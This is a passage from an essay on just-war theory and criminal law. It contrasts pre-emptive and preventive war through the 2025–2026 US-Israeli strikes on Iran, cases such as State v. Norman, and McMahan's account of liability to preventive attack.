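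They also gave reasons for Israel's timing. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the previous October, Iran would eventually repair them, and Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, could no longer retaliate as heavily as before. These are reasons to think an attack would become harder, whereas Walzer's third condition concerns the danger to the defender if it waits. The two are easy to confuse because a defender that loses the chance to strike may also be in more danger later. But a government that mostly emphasises its enemy's current weakness seems to have prevention in mind.

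President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Eight months later the United States was at war with Iran again, partly over the same programme.

### Iran, from 28 February 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli officials described the operation as pre-emptive and spoke of imminent missile and nuclear threats, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, which noted that neither government had published detailed evidence. Netanyahu said that the aim was to change Iran's regime. Trump said that he was "eliminating imminent threats". Over the following weeks, however, American officials relied less and less on imminence:

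- At the Security Council on the first day, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, spoke of a "grave and mounting danger", in words that Arab News' *US vows to stand by allies, defends strikes on Iran* reported. A mounting danger may still be some way off.
- In its report to Congress, the White House (2026) wrote that the threat had become "untenable". It listed the free flow of shipping among the purposes of the strikes, beside the defence of American forces and of Israel.
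- In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". He wrote that any judgement about imminence must take account of decades of Iranian misconduct.
- On 21 April, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's Legal Adviser wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

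Waltz's letter contains the fullest statement to the Council, and its argument is surprisingly close to Vattel's. Waltz first described Iran's growing power, writing that it had "massively expanded" its missile production since June 2025 so that it could overwhelm air defences and rebuild its nuclear programme behind that shield. He then cited Iran's past conduct, from the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 to its support for Hamas, and wrote that it had refused to negotiate in good faith. He mentioned attacks already under way, but he did not identify a particular attack that Iran was about to make on the United States or Israel when the war began.

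Critics concentrated on that gap. Finucane cited Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now". Members of Congress who had seen the intelligence said it contained no evidence of an imminent threat, and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote the same in his resignation letter of 17 March. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group, argued that a military build-up lasting weeks, alongside three rounds of talks, does not meet Webster's requirement that there be "no moment for deliberation". That argument would also condemn Israel's first strike in 1967, which Walzer's looser test permits, so it has less force under his test.

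The state of the talks is more damaging. On the evening before the attack, Oman, the mediator, said that a peace deal was "within our reach", and it expected technical discussions the following week. Waltz claimed that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. Finucane thinks this cannot be true because the administration kept most of its own experts out of the talks, and he cites reports that the timing depended on a chance to kill Khamenei. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, argued in an article for the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that the two governments attacked because Iran was relatively weak.

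Grunstein (2026), in *War against Iran*, gives the most direct defence of the war as pre-emption. Leonard Grunstein is a retired lawyer, and he points to things that Iran was doing:

- it had deployed naval forces in the Strait of Hormuz;
- it was producing and deploying better missiles and attack drones;
- it was rehearsing swarm attacks and holding exercises with Russia;
- it was activating Hezbollah;
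- it was strengthening its nuclear sites, and in his view it was about to "break out" and build a weapon.

If Iran was doing all of this in order to attack, the strikes would meet Walzer's second condition. But a country that had lost a short war eight months earlier and expected another would also deploy its navy, build missiles and strengthen its nuclear sites. Grunstein replies that Iran's behaviour after the strikes confirms what it intended. By early March it had closed the strait, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and attacked tankers. Iran did these things after the United States and Israel had killed its leader, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

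He also notes that the Security Council never condemned the American and Israeli strikes. On 11 March it condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The lack of condemnation of the strikes contrasts with Resolution 487, but the United States voted for that resolution and could have vetoed any resolution against its own war.

The war had not ended just over nine months after it began. Talks in Islamabad in the spring failed, and a later memorandum between the two countries expired in August, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). In July both sides resumed strikes and the United States reimposed a naval blockade. By early December the fighting over the Strait of Hormuz was the most intense since the summer, according to Swan, Schmitt and Bergman's *Iran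 targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. Iran insisted that it would reopen the strait only when the United States met seven conditions.

The nuclear danger may also have grown. In Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), European officials said that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably buried deep inside a fortified site called Pickaxe Mountain. Iran was refusing to readmit inspectors while the war continued. One official, briefed by his country's intelligence agency, said the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". An American official replied that the blockade was devastating Iran's economy and that the president still had every option for keeping Iran from a weapon. The European officials' evidence weakens the claim that waiting was the more dangerous course, since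 that claim assumed that force would reduce the danger. Even if they are right, their evidence does not settle whether the war was pre-emptive.

### Why the line is hard to hold

The simplest difficulty is that governments choose their own labels. Most people accept pre-emptive war in principle, so a government with a case for preventive war has good reason to call it pre-emptive. In *Thinking Critically about the Iran War*, Fiala traces a shift from a pre-emptive to a preventive justification within Trump's announcement. Trump began with imminent threats and then listed Iranian atrocities, which are evidence of hostility but not of a coming attack.

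Officials can be franker when they explain their reasons later. In November, reporters asked Vice President JD Vance whether the war had been worth it. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) quotes him as answering that a nuclear-armed Iran would use its weapon as leverage or might kill hundreds of thousands of people. This is a serious concern, and it is a preventive reason for war.

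Governments in a long conflict can avoid the question of imminence. If an attack is already under way, a state that strikes is not striking first and does not need to prove that another attack is coming. Cohen and Shany make a careful version of this argument about Israel in 2025. Iran armed and influenced groups that had been attacking Israel for 20 months, had twice fired on Israel directly, and kept promising to do so again. They think it is artificial to treat these events as separate wars. They still hold that each major escalation must be necessary and proportionate, but they would allow a state already at war to act against a future attack sooner than a state at peace could.

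The Legal Adviser went further in April 2026. He argued that a conflict continues until the parties intend to stop fighting and actually do, or until military activity has ended so stably that nobody need expect it to resume. He wrote that the June 2025 ceasefire met neither standard because all sides kept planning for war in case talks failed. In his view, while a conflict lasts, a state need not show again that an attack is imminent, or even that its force is necessary and proportionate, though he thought the operation would meet these requirements anyway. He quoted a 2016 speech in which one of his predecessors had said something similar about imminence in conflicts with armed groups, and he applied it to a war between states.

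Finucane replies that this conflates the law on how armies must behave once they are fighting with the law on whether a state may use force at all. Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but this did not make its full-scale invasion lawful. The American defence secretary himself said in June 2025 that the ceasefire ended the "12-day war". When the United States fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988, it did not cite the 1979 hostage crisis as a justification.

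Finucane has the stronger argument, mainly because the Legal Adviser's second standard was written for a different purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses it to decide how long the rules that protect people in wartime stay in force. Being slow to declare a war over does little harm in that setting, because prisoners and civilians keep their protection for longer. It does much more harm when the same standard decides whether a state may resume bombing. Cohen and Shany accept that the standard was written to decide how long the protective rules last, but they think it also bears on whether a state may resume bombing.

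Both sides can also make this argument. In 1967 Egypt claimed that it was already at war with Israel and that this justified its moves in May. Walzer answered that the same claim would justify Israel's first strike. He preferred to treat the ceasefire as "at least a near-peace", so that whoever broke it had to explain why. In an interview with Kupfer (2026) in *On War*, he remarked that the Korean war ended in deadlock, so one could say that it never ended. If an unfinished war were enough to justify an attack, either Korea could bomb the other tomorrow. In the same interview he said that the religious war against Israel, unlike the others he discussed, "seems perpetual", which gives Israel's defenders some support. But an enemy's permanent hostility does not show that it is attacking now.

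Walzer and the Legal Adviser also disagree about how to interpret limited violence. The Legal Adviser wrote that a state may respond decisively to attacks that the enemy has "specifically calibrated to avoid a larger response", but Walzer thinks such calibration may be a sign of restraint.

The Legal Adviser also argued, in a footnote, that the last effective chance to protect a population from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a weapon and the means to deliver it. Israel made a very similar argument about Osirak, and the United States rejected it in 1981.

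Since February 2026 it has been much easier to claim that a conflict is under way, because the strikes started one. That conflict would excuse further strikes. Trump told reporters in November that Iran had "started the war 51 years ago", which was four years before the revolution that brought the present regime to power.

### What the distinction still does

Hardly anyone in these disputes defends preventive war under that name. Cohen and Shany reject it, and the Legal Adviser based his case on an existing conflict. Governments therefore have to make factual claims that others can test, such as that Iran was preparing an attack or that a war had never stopped. Critics could then use Rubio's remark about enrichment and the defence secretary's remark about the ceasefire to challenge the official case.

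Other governments also act on the distinction. Finucane reports that Spain and, at least at first, Britain restricted military cooperation because they considered the attack illegal. These restrictions made the war harder to fight but did not stop it.

The distinction between pre-emption and prevention can also separate different uses of force within one war. In late November American aircraft were striking Iranian missile sites along the strait almost every other day, while Iran was firing on commercial ships. Whatever one thinks of the blockade, those strikes answered attacks that were happening. Rosenberg (2026), in *Israel presses Trump to renew major strikes on Iran*, reported on 3 December that Israel was urging the United States to bomb suspected nuclear and chemical weapons sites so that Iran could not use such weapons later. Trump said the next day that new Israeli strikes would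 "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Officials who had seen the most extensive plans warned that carrying them out could kill tens of thousands of Iranians. The fighting in the strait does not justify those deaths, so Israel and the United States would need evidence that Iran was preparing to use the weapons.

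## Why self-defence requires imminence

A government that wants to strike early usually argues that force is necessary now, even if the attack is far off. Criminal defendants make the same argument, and judges have had to explain why necessity alone is not enough. An influential American example is the Supreme Court of North Carolina's decision in *State v. Norman* (1989), about a woman who shot her sleeping husband.

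### Judy Norman's case

Judy Norman was 39 and had been married to J. T. Norman for almost 25 years. According to the evidence at her trial, he had abused her for about 20 of them. He threw bottles at her, put out cigarettes on her skin, made her eat pet food and forced her to earn money as a prostitute. She left him several times, and each time he found her, brought her home and beat her.

In June 1985 the police arrested J. T. for drunk driving, and he came out of jail angrier than ever. He beat her all that day. In the evening she told sheriff's deputies she could not take any more. They said they needed a warrant, but she feared he would kill her if she sought one. Within an hour she swallowed a bottle of pills, and J. T. told the paramedics to let her die. The next day she went to a mental health centre to discuss having him committed for treatment. When she warned him of this, he said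 he would see them coming and cut her throat first. That night he made her lie on the floor beside his bed. Once he was asleep, she carried a crying grandchild to her mother's house, took a pistol from her mother's purse, came back and shot him three times in the back of the head.

Prosecutors charged her with first-degree murder. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider self-defence, and the jurors convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, for which she received six years in prison. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that order. The Supreme Court ruled only on whether jurors should hear the self-defence argument, and held that they should not.

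The majority defined an imminent danger as one that the victim must meet instantly and cannot guard against by calling on other people or the law. J. T. had been asleep for some time, so in the majority's view his wife had "ample time and opportunity" to try something else. An expert had testified that she believed her death was inevitable, but the majority replied that believing something will happen at some indefinite time is different from believing it is about to happen. They reasoned that the imminence requirement keeps deadly force as a last resort and allows a court to determine reliably that an attack would have come and would have been deadly. Without it, they feared, "homicidal self-help" would become lawful based on wives' own predictions.

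They also noted that J. T. had apparently never caused his wife a life-threatening injury. This separate point concerns how serious the harm would have been, and would have counted against her even if he had been awake.

Justice Martin dissented. He thought jurors could have seen the abuse as one continuing assault, lasting three days or even twenty years, that J. T.'s sleep did not interrupt. For a woman in that position, he argued, the next attack was always imminent. Most of this argument keeps the imminence requirement but interprets it broadly, though Martin also quoted a 1987 case's statement of the state's self-defence test that does not mention imminence.

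Seven years later, in *State v. Grant*, the Supreme Court of North Carolina declined to overrule the decision. Justice Parker, who had written the Court of Appeals opinion in Judy Norman's favour, concurred. Maryland's highest court has been more lenient. The Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017) reports that it held that an abused wife who had hired a contract killer could argue imperfect self-defence, a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter.

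### A kidnapper who sets a date

It is hard to be sure what else Judy Norman could have done. Paul Robinson, an American scholar of criminal law, devised a case that removes this doubt. A kidnapper locks a man up and says he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, giving the captive a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thought the captive need not wait until the kidnapper is about to kill him, because what matters is how soon the victim has to act. Even Ferzan, who supports the traditional requirement in *Defending Imminence*, agrees that the captive may act before then.

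The usual common-law formula requires the attack to be "imminent", whereas the Model Penal Code requires the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary", though the attack must still belong to "the present occasion". Hawaii has largely adopted the Code's rule, and a defender there need not wait while the assailant loads his gun, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-304*. New Jersey has adopted it too but, unlike the Code, also requires the defender's belief to be reasonable, according to New Jersey Courts' *Justification* (2023), the standard jury instruction.

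Robinson worried that even under the Code, the captive would have to wait until the final morning to defend himself, since only then would it be his last chance. Waiting might spare both lives if the kidnapper changed his mind, but the kidnapper might also decide to kill a day early.

Courts in states that follow the Code have also tended to read it strictly. Allhoff describes a Nebraska prisoner, Schroeder, who owed a violent cellmate $3,000 in gambling debts. The cellmate threatened to sell the debt to other prisoners, who could collect it by rape, and said one night that he might collect some of it himself while Schroeder slept. Schroeder lay awake for some hours and then stabbed him in the neck with a table knife. The state's Supreme Court found that nothing except the threat suggested an imminent assault, and upheld the trial court's refusal to let the jury consider self-defence. A dissenting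 judge thought that the whole night could have been one "present occasion". Alaska's statute did not mention imminence, but judges found the requirement in its definition of "force".

### Imminence as evidence of necessity

Many criminal lawyers think that imminence matters only because it usually shows that force is necessary. Someone in Ruth's position on the Wednesday can normally call the police. On this view, imminence should not be required when there is better evidence that force is necessary, as there is in the captive's case. Richard Rosen proposed a compromise in which jurors would hear the usual instruction on imminence unless the defendant produced substantial evidence that the killing was necessary even though the danger was not imminent. Under his rule, jurors might still have convicted Judy Norman if prosecutors had satisfied them that J. T. was not going to kill or gravely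 injure her, or that the police, flight or milder force would have saved her.

Ferzan objects that a need to kill can arise before the other person has done anything. She imagines a man having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend suspects nothing, but he is jealous, carries a gun and draws faster than the lover. The lover has good reason to think the wife will one day confess and her husband will then shoot him before he can react. If a person may defend himself as early as he needs to in order to succeed, the lover may shoot his friend today.

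She makes a similar point with probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will try to kill you, and a 70 per cent chance that you could stop him if you acted now. Later, there may be a 70 per cent chance that he will try and only a 30 per cent chance that you could stop him. If necessity were the only test, you would be allowed to act now, even though he probably won't try to kill you.

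Robinson can answer the affair example with his own rule, which allows force only against an aggressor who unjustifiably threatens harm, because the friend is not one. But relying on that rule means accepting much of Ferzan's point, since the defender must then show something about the other person as well as about his own need. The rule also does not settle how probable an attack must be once someone has made a threat.

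### Imminence as the start of aggression

Ferzan herself thinks that imminence marks the point at which another person's conduct becomes aggression. Her example is an English case of 1884, in which sailors who had been adrift for twenty days with almost nothing to eat killed and ate the cabin boy, Richard Parker. The court refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder. If Parker had lunged at one of them with a knife, killing him might have been equally necessary, but it would then have been self-defence. Necessity and self-defence also differ over compensation. In an American case from 1910, a shipowner who reasonably kept his boat tied to someone else's dock in a storm had to pay for the damage, whereas a defender owes an attacker nothing.

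Ferzan concludes that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that aggression requires an act. A hostile intention is not enough, since people often hold intentions conditionally or drop them. She applies the same reasoning to states. If hostile plans and weapons were enough, India and Pakistan might each have a right to attack the other, and nobody could tell which of them was defending itself.

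Ferzan was writing soon after the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which the Bush administration justified partly as self-defence. The administration argued that once an enemy used weapons of mass destruction, it would be too late to act. When no such weapons turned up, Bush said that Saddam Hussein would have been a danger if he had acquired them. Ferzan points out that this argument succeeds if necessity is the only test for self-defence, because the best time to stop him may well have been before he had the weapons. She thinks the war was not self-defence, because Iraq had committed no aggression against the United States.

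Aggression does not always come just before the harm, which is a difficulty for Ferzan. She discusses Robert Schopp's case of two hikers who are crossing a desert and have almost run out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other. He now overtakes his victim, holding a box of rat poison, and vows to poison the next water hole after filling his own canteen. The victim has a sprained ankle and cannot catch up. Ferzan thinks the victim may kill the poisoner at once, and she admits that the imminence requirement is sometimes too strict. But if a vow, a box of poison and some earlier attempts to kill count as aggression, then J. T. Norman's threats and record of violence might too, and so might the conduct of the man who buys a knife on Wednesday to use on Ruth on Friday.

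Ferzan concedes that it may be hard to say how far an aggressor must have gone. Even a vague line would exclude the jealous friend, who has done nothing, and a state that might one day build a weapon. She also does not need to stretch imminence to cover the two cases that seem to count most against it, because she thinks both victims were already under attack. A kidnapping continues until the captive is free, and he may use deadly force to end it, whatever the kidnapper plans to do at the end of the week. If Judy Norman could not leave, she was also a captive and had a right to free herself, even if J. T. never meant to kill her.

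This argument is persuasive about the captive, but it leaves out some women who are in real danger. Ferzan would not treat a woman as a hostage if she stayed only because leaving would be socially or economically difficult. The idea of captivity also does not help Nelda Lane, a Texan who had already left her husband. He phoned her after midnight and said he would track her down and kill her, and he told two friends something similar. After a sleepless night she drove eight miles to the house and shot him while he slept. An appeal court upheld her murder conviction.

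### Leaving force to the state

Another explanation is that the state normally has a monopoly on force, and private people may use it only when the state cannot act in time. George Fletcher, a theorist of criminal law, argued that individuals regain the right to use force when danger is so close that the police cannot step in. This fits the English trial judge's direction about leaving force to the police. Under this explanation, the captive may also act, since he cannot call anyone.

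Benjamin Zipursky objected that Fletcher had explained why force should be lawful when an attack is imminent, which hardly anyone doubts, but not why it should be unlawful at other times, even when the police have had the chance to act and done nothing. On the day Judy Norman shot her husband, her mother called the sheriff's department, and nobody came. Fletcher regarded many killings by abused wives as retaliation, but Ferzan thinks Fletcher's theory ought to favour a woman whom the police have failed to protect. If it does, the argument again depends on whether force was necessary.

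A defender of the state's monopoly on force could reply that the state keeps its authority even when it uses it badly. If people could overrule the police whenever they thought them useless, little of the monopoly would remain. In another case from Allhoff, a Vietnamese worker on an Alaskan fishing boat assaulted a fellow Vietnamese immigrant named Ha, came after him with a hammer and threatened to kill him. The next morning Ha found the man and shot him in the back. He argued that his background and poor English would have made going to the police useless. A court would understandably hesitate to make that a defence. The reply is much weaker when officers know of the danger and do not come, because the victim would then have to accept the risk of death for the sake of an orderly system.

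The Security Council is the nearest thing states have to a police force. Critics of the imminence requirement argue that the Council is a poor substitute, because it is more political than a local police force and may decline to acknowledge an obvious threat. A state that the Council ignores is in some ways like Judy Norman, though it usually has an army to defend itself if the attack comes.

### Guarding against mistaken predictions

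The North Carolina judges also worried about the reliability of predictions. Joshua Dressler, another American scholar, argues that people are harder to predict than tornadoes because they can choose to do something else, and that the risk of error grows as the predicted event gets further away. The Nebraska judges thought it dangerous to legalise "preventive assaults" on the basis of threats alone. Ferzan classes this as another argument about necessity, since nobody needs to stop an attack that is not going to happen. But it is also a reason for a fixed rule, because if frightened people tend to overestimate distant dangers, it may be safer to forbid them to act on their own estimates than to let a jury examine each estimate afterwards.

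How soon an attack is due is only a rough guide to how certain it is, however. The kidnapper's plan is a week away, but he has announced it and locked up his victim. Bernhard Goetz, who shot four youths on the New York subway after they had asked him for money, was guessing about the next few moments. Some abused women can probably predict violence better than a stranger could. In 1984 New Jersey's Supreme Court thought that a woman whose husband had beaten her as often as once a week for seven years might be particularly good at judging how violent he was about to be. Jeremy Horder adds that a strict rule favours aggressors, because the defender bears the risk of waiting to see what they will do.

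A woman's prediction may also be hard to test in court, because the only other witness to much of the abuse is dead. Martin replied in his dissent that this difficulty is common in self-defence cases. Judy Norman also had other witnesses, including her husband's best friend. The danger of error therefore seems a better reason to demand strong evidence than to refuse to hear it. That danger is a stronger objection to action by governments, which often rely on secret intelligence and rarely have to put it before a jury.

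### Whether necessity can replace imminence

Allhoff argues that necessity should override imminence because, if a victim can save himself only by using force now, a rule that makes him wait in effect denies him any defence. He intends the argument to hold under any theory of self-defence. He accepts that imminence helps to prevent gratuitous force, but he thinks hard cases should be decided by whether the force was necessary. Schroeder might well lose under this rule too, because he could have reported the threat to the warden. He had already asked to change cells, apparently without success, but Allhoff does not think this excused him from asking again.

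Allhoff also argues from stand-your-ground laws, like the one that would have acquitted the Florida taxi driver. Nearly every state lets people stand their ground at home, and many extend this to other places. He thinks that since the law already permits some unnecessary force against imminent attacks, we should be more open to necessary force against attacks that are not imminent. This part of his case is less convincing, because these laws excuse people from retreating only when they already face an attack. Legislators may be willing to waive necessity for such people because the attack is what chiefly justifies the force, as Ferzan holds.

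Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Self-Defense and Imminence* that necessity cannot replace imminence, because the test of necessity depends on whether there is an attack. Suppose a victim is almost certain to survive if she shoots her attacker, and has a 99 per cent chance of surviving if she uses a taser. If "necessary" meant the mildest means that could work, she would have to use the taser, and about one innocent person would die in every hundred such attacks. Steinhoff prefers the rule in German law, under which a defender need only choose the mildest of the means that promise a safe, instant and conclusive defence. Under that rule, this victim may shoot.

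The rule of self-defence is very generous to the defender and very harsh on the person she shoots. Steinhoff thinks this is fair when that person is attacking or about to attack, but misplaced when he may only attack later. Dropping imminence would extend a rule designed for attackers to people who are neither attacking nor about to. Steinhoff requires the attack to be imminent, but not the harm. He thinks you may defend yourself now against someone who is about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill you in ten years.

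Steinhoff still allows some force against more distant threats, under a separate justification that he calls "justifying defensive emergency". This justification sets tighter limits on the defender than self-defence does. It also permits the person targeted to fight back against lethal force, which would be wrong against justified self-defence.

That gives an awkward result in Judy Norman's case. If her sleeping husband was not attacking her, she might still have been justified in shooting him, but he would have been entitled to shoot her if he had woken in time. This is hard to accept about a man who had abused her all day, and it is a reason to treat her captivity as an attack, as Ferzan does. Steinhoff's distinction is easier to accept between states. If a country bombs its neighbour's reactor because it fears what the neighbour may do in ten years, few people would blame the neighbour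 for shooting at the aircraft.

The four explanations of the requirement have different implications for the two cases and for a state that fears a distant attack.

| Purpose of imminence | Judy Norman | The captive | State facing a distant threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that force is necessary | A jury should decide whether she had any other way to save herself | May kill the kidnapper if waiting would endanger his only means of escape | May strike if it really has no other way to defend itself |
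| Start of aggression | May kill if she could not leave, because captivity is itself an attack | May kill the kidnapper, who is already attacking him | May not strike in self-defence until the other state has begun some aggression |
| Division of authority with the state | Should rely on the police; whether their failure restores her right is disputed | May kill the kidnapper, because he cannot call the police | Should go to the Security Council; whether it may act if the Council does not is disputed |
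| Safeguard against error | May not kill on an uncertain prediction | Must wait under a strict rule, although the prediction is unusually reliable | May not strike on a forecast that outsiders cannot test |

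## Harming people who have not yet attacked

Most arguments for striking early are weakest in their predictions. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, describes a case without that weakness, which he calls the Unmobilized Military. A government's spies have decisive evidence that the leaders of a neighbouring country are preparing to invade in a year's time. Talks would be useless, and waiting would make defence harder and lead to more deaths. A strike now would mainly hit the neighbour's soldiers, who are training at their bases and know nothing of the plan. McMahan uses the example to show that Doyle's standards for preventive action omit the question of what the people under attack have done to lose their right to life.

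### What could justify killing them

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan considers four grounds for intentionally killing someone: desert, consent, liability and lesser evil. He sets aside the first two for preventive war. Desert doesn't apply because people can deserve punishment only for what they have already done, while a preventive war responds to harm that has not happened. As for consent, some philosophers think that soldiers agree to become targets once a war has begun, but McMahan knows of nobody who thinks that they agree to a surprise attack in peacetime.

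In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan imagines a rare combination of genes that gives its bearers a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, even after the best treatment. Doctors find it in a five-year-old boy who already torments animals but has committed no crime. It may be permissible for society to lock him up for life, but doing so would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation, including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

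In the other case, an illness will temporarily paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining his plan to a confederate, and you find the details in his diary. He is a former psychiatrist and persuades the police that you are delusional. Only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if nothing else will save you, and that you would not wrong him by doing so.

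The child's future violence is at least as predictable as the enemy's, yet only the enemy is liable. So a high probability of future violence is not enough to make someone liable. The person must also be responsible for something that raises the risk of wrongful harm, and most of the difficulty about preventive war is deciding what counts.

Saying that soldiers are legitimate targets simply because they are soldiers does not avoid the difficulty. An American soldier who walked onto a Swedish base today and killed someone in uniform would be committing murder, even under orders. Restricting the rule to wartime does not help much. A government that launches a surprise attack could then make its victims liable to be killed merely by intending the attack as an act of war. If the victims' government responded with diplomacy and peace held, there would have been no war, so the same killings would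 be murders. McMahan thinks it absurd that either government could settle the dead soldiers' moral status in this way.

### Who might be liable in advance

McMahan does not give a league table, but his papers imply a rough ranking.

| Group | What they have done to raise the risk | Claim to liability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who have decided on aggression | Formed the intention and set the plan going | Strong |
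| Officials who prepare it | Drawn up plans or built weapons for it | Strong if they know the purpose, much weaker if they do not |
| Volunteers who would obey | Joined an army that might foreseeably fight an unjust war | Moderate, and stronger if their government had a record of aggression |
| Conscripts who would obey | Let the army induct them, usually under pressure | Weak, and absent if they had no real choice |
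| Soldiers who would not fight | Given others reason to expect that they would | Very weak or absent |
| Civilians | Usually nothing beyond paying taxes or voting | Usually absent |

Leaders are considered first because they create the danger. McMahan holds that merely forming an intention to murder can make a person liable, because it puts the intended victim at much greater risk. Someone must bear the burden of that risk, and he thinks it should be the person who wrongly created it. He extends this to a person who is still deciding whether to murder. If that person's deliberations raise your chance of being murdered from almost nothing to 10 per cent, and you can act only now, McMahan asks why you should bear that risk to spare that person.

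McMahan's view goes well beyond Ferzan's, which requires an act of aggression. It also seems too harsh. A man who considers committing a murder and is then appalled at himself would have been liable to be killed while he was considering it, on a one-in-ten chance that he would do it. McMahan does require the risk to be high enough to make killing proportionate, but he does not say how high. He admits that the argument has no practical use, since nobody can detect a bare intention and there is nearly always some other way to prevent the murder. A government's intentions are even harder to know, because many people with conflicting aims shape what it does. In the 2006 paper he suggests looking back at last month's newspapers and counting how many predictions about states came true.

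Officials who prepare an attack leave better evidence. Planning some crimes is already a crime, and McMahan thinks that planning and preparation can make a person liable before the attack. A staff officer who knowingly organises an unjust invasion is almost as responsible as the leaders. An engineer who works on a missile that her government has always described as a deterrent is much less responsible, even if her work contributes more to the attack. Governments have nevertheless killed such people, as Israel did with Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025. *Assassination*, an article about earlier killings of scientists in Iran's nuclear programme, notes that scientists are legally civilians, but that some theories of just war extend part of a combatant's status to civilians who are responsible for unjust threats.

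### Soldiers who would obey

Volunteers are the hardest group, and McMahan's view of them changed. In 2006 he rejected the idea that soldiers are liable simply because they would obey an order to fight. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s had shown that most people will hurt others if an authority tells them to, so the idea would make most people liable. McMahan found it more plausible that enlisting could make a soldier liable, because enlisting is an act, but he granted this only for the sake of argument.

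By 2007 he was defending the idea himself. In its latest form, McMahan's account says that unmobilised soldiers can be liable when three things are true:

1. They chose to be in the military.
2. They would fight if their government ordered them to.
3. Their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war unless someone prevents it.

The element of choice is meant to protect schoolchildren. In a country with universal conscription, it may be certain that today's pupils will be fighting an unjust war in three years, but they have not yet made any decision that explains why. Soldiers have made such a decision, knowing that armies sometimes fight unjust wars and that very few soldiers refuse to go, and many have sworn an oath of obedience. McMahan recalls an American colonel who firmly believed that the Iraq war was unjust but said he would fight in it to the best of his ability if the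 army sent him.

The account implies, uncomfortably, that a soldier can be liable to attack when another who behaved worse is not. Suppose one soldier joined the army of a peaceful democracy for admirable reasons, but its leaders have secretly decided on aggression. Across the border, another soldier joined the army of a notorious aressor, whose leaders have privately given up war. The first soldier is liable and the second is not. McMahan accepts that this is bad moral luck. He replies that good reasons for joining protect a soldier from blame, but that only being right about the facts would protect him from liability. He softens the result by making liability a matter of degree. Soldiers who should have expected an unjust war are more liable than soldiers who had no reason to expect one, so a threat that barely justifies attacking the first group would not justify attacking the second.

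Another question is whether anyone may promise this kind of obedience. In an exchange in Boston Review, McMahan wrote that none of his critics had offered a convincing argument that a person may enlist and so commit himself to kill in whatever war his superiors order. If he is right, even a well-meaning volunteer takes a moral risk with other people's lives. But enlisting also helps protect a country from attack, and someone who refused to join any army that might one day act wrongly could not join one at all.

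Lazar (2010) raises a more general objection in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*. He examines McMahan's claim that a person can be liable to attack even if he is only minimally responsible for a threat, meaning that he made a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to it. In Lazar's example, a gunsmith legally sells a weapon to a man, who then uses it to attack his former boss. She is blameless, but she chose a risky trade and contributed to the attack, so she seems to be minimally responsible. Ordinary citizens of a modern state contribute in similar ways to what their government does. If minimal responsibility is enough for liability, a great many civilians are liable to attack. If it is not enough, a great many soldiers are not liable, and since nobody can tell on a battlefield which soldiers are liable, even a just war may become impossible to fight.

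Lazar was writing about wars already under way, where soldiers are shooting. His dilemma is worse for preventive war, because neither the soldiers nor the civilians are fighting yet. McMahan can answer that a soldier will do the killing himself, while a taxpayer contributes very little. That difference is real, but it concerns how much and how directly each person contributes to the harm, so McMahan needs more than minimal responsibility to explain why the soldier is liable and the taxpayer is not.

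### Conscripts and soldiers who would refuse

McMahan thinks most conscripts are still liable to some degree, because they could have refused and gone to prison. He holds that people are responsible for choices they make under pressure, even if they are not to blame. He compares them to a person who harms someone innocent under duress, who may have to pay compensation although most people would have done the same. But the pressure reduces the degree of responsibility, and in 2006 McMahan described the liability of conscripts who do not know what their government is planning as very low. On his account, conscripts whom the army seized at gunpoint are not liable.

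Other soldiers escape liability because they would never take part. Some would refuse an unjust order, some would be ill, and if the invasion is a year away, many would have left the army. These soldiers have still led their neighbours to expect that they would fight, and McMahan considers whether this might be enough to make them liable. He imagines a lover of horror films whose friends hire a large actor to burst in and pretend to be a killer. The man has a pistol in his pocket and, reasonably terrified, shoots the actor dead. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the foolish prank made the actor liable to be killed, and a soldier who joined in good faith has done nothing as reckless. He suggests, more tentatively, that soldiers who would not have fought may have a weaker complaint than other innocent victims, and may even lack a right to shoot back.

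### When the victims are not liable

A strike that would kill people who are not liable to be killed needs a lesser-evil justification. According to McMahan, it must save more people than it kills if the deaths are a side effect, and substantially more if they are intended as a means. Both comparisons must allow for the chance that the threatened attack would never have happened.

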